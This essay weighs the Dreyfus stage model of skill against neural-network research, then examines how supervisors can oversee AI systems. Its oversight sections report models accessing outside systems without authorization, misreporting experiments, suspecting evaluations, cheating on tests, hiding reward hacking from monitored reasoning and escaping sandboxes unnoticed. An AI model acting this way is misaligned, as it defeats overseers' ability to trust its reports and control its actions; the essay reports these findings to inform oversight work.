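| Source of the expert's response | The brothers' verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Unconscious reasoning from a theory of the field | Implausible, because experts respond too fast and are rarely aware of any such theory |
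| Brain changes caused by trial, error and examples alone | Rejected, because a network trained this way generalizes unpredictably |
| Tens of thousands of stored cases, compared with the present one | Rejected, because nobody can say how to measure similarity or combine conflicting cases |
| Brain changes caused by experience, on top of early formal instruction | Their own view |

The Dreyfus brothers held that the rules taught to a beginner have a lasting effect on how later experience changes the brain. This view implies that learners with the same early instruction should respond alike to new cases. Looking for the rules themselves in an expert's brain would not test the view, because nobody could find them there.

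The brothers' argument for this is that a network has so many adjustable weights that even tens of thousands of training cases do not determine them all. Two networks can therefore agree on every training case and still disagree on a new one. Similarly, the sequence 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if each number doubles, but with 14 if the gaps grow by two. The brothers write that if networks differ this much, "there is little reason to trust any particular one's responses to new cases".

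Human experts have also seen different cases in different orders, yet the Dreyfus brothers say that experts tend to agree. In their account, similar lessons make beginners' brains similar, and later experience rarely makes them very different. The brothers give no figures for this agreement, and it has limits, which is why script concordance tests are scored to allow for disagreement among experts.

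In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus had described the same problem without proposing early instruction as a solution. They suggested that a network might need a humanlike body, needs and emotions to share our sense of which generalizations are reasonable. Designers could restrict how a network generalizes, but the brothers objected that it would then show only the designers' intelligence and could not adapt to other contexts.

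### Expert skill without a rules-first stage

In their 1992 paper, the Dreyfus brothers saw no obvious theoretical reason why networks could not succeed in isolated domains such as chess, where bodily needs and social behaviour matter little. People often attribute the opposite view to Hubert Dreyfus. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, trace one version of this claim to his 1965 report, which mentioned that a 10-year-old novice had beaten a particular program. Newspapers later turned this into a prediction that no computer would ever beat a 10-year-old.

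Strong computer chess therefore doesn't refute the brothers, but the way networks achieved it counts against them. They thought a designer would first have to model how a beginner forms and combines concepts, and "then, and only then" train the network on massive experience. AlphaZero started with random weights and trained on massive experience from the beginning. The chess transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's estimates also reached grandmaster level without such preparation.

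The brothers were more pessimistic about general artificial intelligence than about isolated domains, and saw no ground for optimism about it in the coming century. Language models now write code to a professional standard and diagnose difficult medical cases, though their developers did not teach them rules before cases. A network therefore doesn't need to start with rules to become broadly competent. But the argument about generalization could still be right, because two equally skilled networks might respond differently to a new case.

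### How far networks trained alike agree

An early test supported the brothers' prediction. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On familiar kinds of sentences, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The team then tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

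Later studies repeated pretraining as well. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was similar across nearly all runs of the same size, and the runs went through the same learning phases. To compare individual answers, the team used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

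On two sets of science questions, κ, which measures agreement between models beyond chance, peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. The 1992 paper warned of networks "differing completely", but these models ended up about halfway between chance and complete agreement.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of five training runs at each model size. The runs' predictions became more alike until about step 256, while the models were learning how common each word is, then diverged until about step 2,000, as the models began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ended about as different as they had started.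 The runs agreed most on common words and least on rare ones, for which a model has the fewest training examples.

Yang and Park (2026) ran the closest modern test of the 1992 argument in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about distances and other relations between cities, but withheld the cities' coordinates. They then trained each network to calculate angles between lines joining cities. In every training example for this task, the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test examples combined cities from both groups.

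The networks' pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other, and the typical network got 89% of the familiar kind of question right. On the mixed questions, the networks' best scores ranged from 7% to 50%. For most networks, repeating only the second phase of training made much less difference, so the outcome depended mainly on what happened in pretraining.

Yang and Park then adjusted two poor networks so that their internal activity resembled that of one of the best. The two networks' scores on mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%, while training them to copy the good network's outputs left them at about 7%. So a learner's early state can determine what it learns from later experience, as the brothers thought. But the useful early state here was an internal map of the cities that a network had learned from examples, without formal instruction. Transferring internal activity also helped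 language models with 160 and 410 million parameters combine separately learned facts, though most of the evidence comes from the invented task.

Developers rarely train today's largest models many times over, so the available evidence on whether these results apply to them comes from comparing different models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Some wrong options may be more tempting than others, but these shared mistakes are still nearly the reverse of what the 1992 worry described.

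Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models will accept the same false claim:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8%. The team used probes to read verdicts from 15 models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly.

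The similarity between models is easy to overstate. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for metaphors about time in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested. They also found that a common measure of similarity often gives high scores to answers that express different ideas, only because they respond to the same request. Without comparable human answers, we can't tell whether the models are unusually uniform.

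The Dreyfus brothers were right that training cases leave some responses to chance, but wrong that no two networks would generalize similarly. The similarity seems to increase with network size.

### Trying formal rules first

Some researchers have tried something like the brothers' remedy by training networks on formal material before ordinary text. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) started with invented formal languages. A model with 1 billion parameters trained this way reached the same loss on ordinary text with a third fewer tokens.

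In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained a smaller model on logical derivations, such as getting from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". Given the premises and the conclusion to reach, the model learned to predict the next step. After a further 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, it averaged 87.4% on 17 language tasks, compared with 77.3% for a model that had started with text. Its internal organization was also still different, which fits the idea of a lasting imprint. But a model that had started with sorting and similar procedures scored only 76.8%, so not all formal training helps.

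Early training can also make networks more alike, but the effect depends on the training material. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained the same network three times and recorded which attention heads became induction heads. Without shared early training, no two runs used the same heads. The overlap between runs was 83% after shared early training on English, 87% after training on sequences of word classes, such as noun and verb, and 3% after training on a formal language of nested and crossing brackets.

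The networks in these experiments were never given rules in words. They learned formal patterns by predicting examples, as they later learned English. The researchers also did not measure whether networks trained first on the same formal patterns agree more on unfamiliar cases, as the 1992 paper predicts they would. The cure remains untested, though networks have become skilled without it.

### The rules and concepts in human text

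A defender of the brothers could reply that language models learned from more than cases, because their training text contains rules, explanations and concepts from people who had lessons, bodies and needs. Pretraining might therefore supply much of what the brothers expected instruction and social life to provide, and it could explain why models from different companies generalize in similar ways.

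Martin and Williams develop a related idea from Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue stored 700,000 games by strong players. When a position had occurred before, it looked up which moves people had chosen, how strong those players were and how the games had ended. It could sometimes choose a move this way without searching. Martin and Williams call the stored games a sedimentation of human intelligence. They argue that Hubert Dreyfus overlooked this possibility because he assumed that a program could get an expert's knowledge only through rules the expert could state.

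This helps explain how language models became competent, but it doesn't support the claim that rules must come first. Deep Blue benefited from what experts did, including things they could not put into words. The analogy is limited because Deep Blue's stored games helped only in positions that appeared in them, whereas a trained network also responds to new ones. The reply doesn't apply to AlphaZero, which learned without human games.

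Records of behaviour can even yield rules that the experts did not supply. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had language models explain the know-how behind experts' decisions. These explanations improved other people's decisions more than the experts' own did. This supports the claim that experts cannot fully state what they know, but also suggests that some of what they leave out can be stated.

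### Nine cases against five claims

The table compares the nine cases with the five claims of the stage models. "Mixed" means the evidence conflicts or has two reasonable readings. "Untested" means the studies did not observe what the claim describes. For the claim that rules come first, the table uses the 1992 version, which includes networks without an instructor.

| Case | Rules come first | The order is fixed | Changes are of kind | Deliberation gives way to intuition | Experts cannot state their rules |
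| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero's training | Contradicted | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Untested |
| Fast chess judgment | Contradicted | Untested | Untested | Mixed | Untested |
| Grokking | Contradicted | Contradicted | Supported | Untested | Untested |
| Order of language learning | Contradicted | Mixed | Supported | Untested | Untested |
| Scaling studies | Untested | Contradicted | Mixed | Contradicted | Untested |
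| Training on written reasoning | Contradicted | Contradicted | Mixed | Mixed | Untested |
| Addition | Untested | Untested | Contradicted | Contradicted | Mixed |
| Clinical and professional judgment | Untested | Untested | Untested | Contradicted | Untested |
| Training for conduct | Contradicted | Untested | Untested | Mixed | Mixed |

The claim that rules come first fits the cases worst, because an untrained network can't yet understand a rule. The clearest evidence comes from chess and grokking, where the training data contained no written rules. Under the 1980 version of the claim, nearly every entry in the column for this claim would be "untested".

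The claim that the changes are of kind is the best supported. The evidence comes from studies that examined networks' internal workings during training, where researchers could watch one mechanism form while another was still producing the answers. The addition study contradicts the claim, but it is weaker evidence because it began with a model that could already add.

Deliberation doesn't reliably give way to intuition because networks start with fast answers, and the slower methods that developers add often remain more accurate.

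The column on stating rules is mostly empty because chess and grokking networks produce no explanations, and most of the language-model studies did not compare an explanation with the computation behind it. The row for clinical and professional judgment is nearly empty because those studies tested only finished models. As a result, the stage models have the least evidence in clinical and professional work, where judgment matters most.

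### Three meanings of skipping a stage

The claim that a network skipped a stage can mean that the stage never occurred, that it occurred but no one observed it, or that it occurred out of order.

AlphaZero, the fast chess networks and the grokking networks never went through a stage of following instructed rules. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer also skipped slow calculation, because Stockfish had done it beforehand. Researchers have also suppressed stages of language learning, with different effects. BERT learned less grammar without its grammatical attention, while another model did about as well as usual without much of its copying stage.

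Researchers can miss a stage if they save too few checkpoints or measure the wrong thing. In Fehlauer and colleagues' study, the loss fell steadily while the runs first became more alike and then less alike, so anyone tracking only the loss would have missed both phases. The addition study may have missed an earlier, cruder method. Scaling studies and tests of clinical judgment mostly examine finished models, so they cannot show whether a stage was missed or never happened.

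In the remaining cases, the stages came in a different order. Grokking networks memorized cases before they developed a general procedure. Language models gave fast answers before reinforcement learning made long reasoning routine, and they learned from descriptions of many decisions before developers trained them on rules of conduct. AlphaZero, one of the networks that never followed instructed rules, also belongs here because it settled its piece values late, whereas human beginners learn them first.

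## What skipped stages mean for oversight

A hospital gives junior doctors simple tasks before hard ones because it expects their skill to grow in roughly that order. If an AI system acquired its skills in a different order, or skipped some stages, a supervisor who expects the usual order may trust it with work it does badly.

### How hospitals widen a trainee's responsibility

Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed in 2005 that hospitals should extend trust one activity at a time. An entrustable professional activity is a unit of work, such as handing patients over at the end of a shift, that a supervisor can leave to a trainee who has shown enough skill at it. He and his colleagues later described five levels of supervision:

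| Level | What the trainee may do |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Watch, but not carry out the activity |
| 2 | Carry it out with a supervisor in the room |
| 3 | Carry it out with a supervisor quickly available |
| 4 | Carry it out without supervision |
| 5 | Supervise others who are learning it |

The same doctor can be at level 4 for handovers and level 2 for inserting a chest drain. Rating each task separately suits the uneven skills of language models better than assigning one stage to the whole person. But each promotion is still a prediction about patients the trainee has not yet met. Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2008), in *Point-of-Care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work*, found that supervisors making such predictions consider whether trainees know their limits, tell the truth and work conscientiously, as well as how skilled they are.

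Four assumptions make the prediction reasonable. Someone who handles difficult cases can usually handle easy ones. Beginners' weaknesses tend to show early, while a senior colleague is nearby. Trainees can explain their decisions, which helps supervisors find misunderstandings. Supervisors went through similar training, so they know where beginners go wrong.

### Which assumptions fail for AI

The first assumption, that a model that passes hard tasks will also pass easy ones, is becoming less misleading on short questions, where Kelly and colleagues found the newest models much more consistent than earlier ones. It is still misleading in professional work. GPT-6 Astra did programming that a manager might take as proof of competence, then reported its own faulty experiment as a finding.

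Early errors are a poor guide for oversight because a model is no longer a beginner when it starts work. It may have gone through the early stages during training, with nobody watching. Once it is working, its serious mistakes can go unnoticed for months, whereas a junior doctor's would probably have a witness. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. One case occurred in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August.

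Models' explanations of how they reached an answer are unreliable too. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had added two numbers by the schoolbook method when it had used a different one. People's explanations can also be wrong, but supervisors have long experience with people's excuses and misunderstandings, and much less with models'.

No supervisor has learned a skill the way a language model does, so a supervisor's memory of being a beginner is less useful for predicting the model's mistakes. An experienced accountant knows which entries new accountants get wrong, but has no similar reason to suspect that a model which has just analysed a company's finances will miscount the bars in a chart. Supervision is still possible, since grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero's moves without having trained like AlphaZero.

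### Testing easy and hard cases repeatedly

One substitute is to test everything that a supervisor would normally take for granted. This requires a lot of tests. Suppose a system passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this happening would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 passes without a failure, the system could still plausibly fail in up to 1% of cases. To lower that limit to one case in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 passes. Hospitals can let a doctor work alone after observing far fewer cases because they assume that the skills shown in those cases carry over to others. Without that assumption, testers need another source of evidence.

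The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the work and that the system behaves the same way in both. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, has found reasons to doubt this. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a December 2026 article on the Chinese news site ifeng. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. The 96% is not a rate of deception, though, because a model can suspect a test and still behave normally.

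Models also cheat on tests of ability, so a score can be too high even when the questions are good. AISI uses an automated monitor to find attempts to cheat and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds, because it may miss some. During one test that a set-up error had made impossible to solve, a model tried to get into AISI's own testing systems and set off a security alert.

Another problem with tests of conduct is that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the benchmarks that companies report (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Testers also cannot test for an ability they have not thought of. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning, but nobody noticed this at its release because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist.

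### Watching a model during training

Developers could look for the missing beginner stage by testing checkpoints. They might find, for example, that a model learned to write a convincing analysis long before it learned to notice a failed experiment. They would then know to check its experiments even if the final model's reports looked good. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) gives another reason to begin before release, warning that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

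Checkpoint tests can still miss a change between two saved copies, and they work only for abilities that testers know how to measure. Results from pretraining may also no longer hold after reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues found that reinforcement learning weakened the effect of the documents their models had read. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

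Experts may also disagree about whether a model has reached a milestone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger from AI systems that automate AI research. METR, an independent evaluation group with access to extensive private data from Anthropic, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on November 5, nearly four months after the date it assessed. An early warning is much less useful if people are still arguing about it after the next model arrives.

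Progress measures, which track a circuit forming inside a network, could in principle give earlier notice, as Howe's warning sign did in small transformers. But they work only for circuits that researchers already understand. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. They also list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk of this research. A developer who monitors one known circuit could miss another that produces the same behaviour.

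### Reading written reasoning

Written reasoning seems closer to a trainee's explanation, because the model produces it before acting. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one advanced AI agent review another's actions and the text it uses to plan them. Monitorability is how well such monitors can catch an AI system doing something undesirable.

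The reasoning is useful only if training leaves it informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Here a shortcut, often called reward hacking, means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. In the passage that Cheng quotes, the results were:

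| What Google measured | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this case as an example of why Google does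 not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

A supervisor who punishes trainees for admitting mistakes may also hear about fewer mistakes. The remedy is similar for trainees and models, which is to check the work itself and keep the explanation separate from the reward. This preserves some information, but a model may still leave out something important.

Models may also need less written working to solve problems. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that monitors depend on and found that many were weakening, some faster than the team had expected. ifeng reports that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. These times estimate the problems' difficulty, not how long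 the models took.

When a language model no longer needs to write out the steps of a task, the change resembles the stage models' move from deliberation to intuition more than anything else in the evidence does. It also makes supervision harder. People usually begin to respond quickly after a long period in which others could watch them work through the steps. A language model that no longer needs to write the steps may give its supervisors less to read just as its tasks become more difficult.

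Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

In another experiment, AISI told models to try to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest simulated sandbox without an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to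 hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

Even complete records have to be searched, and a search can miss incidents. When Anthropic looked for incidents like the four described above, it first had an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts. This search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage had flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring about those records, but people could not have read them all, and a model that reviews another may share its blind spots, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest.

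### Autonomy based on a track record

The nearest equivalent to entrusting a trainee with an activity is to let a system do one kind of work under close review and relax the review as its record improves. A company might first have people approve every refund a model proposes, then only the large ones, then a random sample. This approach doesn't require the model to have gone through any stages. Many copies of a model can build a record much faster than one person.

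A doctor remains the same person after a promotion, but developers replace models every few months. Claude Fable 5.2 did better overall than Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's tasks, but that doesn't show it improved at every activity users had come to trust the old version with. A cautious organization would review a new version more closely than the old one until it had repeated a good part of the old one's record. The same applies if the organization gives the model new tools or a different kind of customer.

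A clean record may also be better evidence of what a system was unable to do than of how it would behave with more power. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment (behaviour that departs from what developers intend) posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

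If limited ability is what keeps a system safe, that safety is a bad basis for giving it more responsibility, because each improvement removes some of the reason for trusting it. A surgeon's years of good work also reflect training and conscience, which the surgeon still has when the operations get harder.

METR's review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who judge a system by its published record may therefore be too optimistic.

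### How AI help affects the supervisors

All these substitutes need people who can recognize bad work. Rousse and Scapini compare generative AI to an elevator that takes people to the upper floors without the years of practice needed to climb there. They think many workers now have to supervise output they could not produce themselves, while AI erodes the entry-level jobs in which people used to develop the judgment needed to supervise it. They acknowledge that the economic data are still unclear.

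The worry about learning has some experimental support. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey received different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. A version that gave teacher-designed hints raised practice scores by 127% and did no clear harm to exam results, which suggests that the effect on learning depended on how the help was designed.

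Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers, most of them junior, who were learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill they would need to supervise an AI programmer. The study covered a single short task, so it can't show whether the gap would close with months of practice.

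Experienced people may lose skill too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. This was not a controlled experiment, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed, but the difference is large enough to justify a proper trial.

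Expertise seems to protect people from an AI system's mistakes, but only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time, and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to about 20% and 46%. A hospital that relies on a doctor to check an AI system's suggestions needs to know how often that doctor catches a wrong one.

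Rousse and Scapini propose apprenticeships in which novices use AI under human mentors, so that the AI helps them gain experience instead of replacing it. The Turkish result makes this plausible, since carefully designed help did not reduce what students could do alone. But an employer pays for the mentor's time now, while the benefit comes years later and may go to another employer.

### Aircraft, drugs and chess engines

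This discussion may give stages too much importance, and treating AI systems as trainees may have been a mistake. People trust aircraft even though aircraft don't develop skill in stages. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without fully understanding how it works, and chess players trust engines whose learning looked nothing like their own. In each case, people rely on tests, records of failures and limits on use.

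The objection is right that oversight doesn't require human-like stages, but drugs and chess engines are easier to oversee than language models for other reasons. A drug's molecule stays the same after the trial and doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. A chess engine's mistake loses a game at worst, and the rules determine who won.

Aircraft are more instructive, because testing alone could not show that they are safe enough. Under American guidance, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the formula above, demonstrating this directly would take three billion hours without such a failure, or over 300,000 years of flying for one aircraft. Engineers instead analyse how the parts can fail and install backups. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in ten billion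 hours. Two language models that check each other don't provide this protection if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Manufactured products can also behave differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and clean their exhaust more thoroughly during them. Researchers found the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI systems is to monitor them in ordinary use, which again raises the problems with monitoring.

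The comparison with products fits some jobs better than others. A program that only reads mammograms can go through trials much like those for a drug, because doctors eventually find out which patients had cancer. Nobody can design such a trial for an agent with access to a company's email, files and code, because its users will keep giving it tasks the testers did not foresee.
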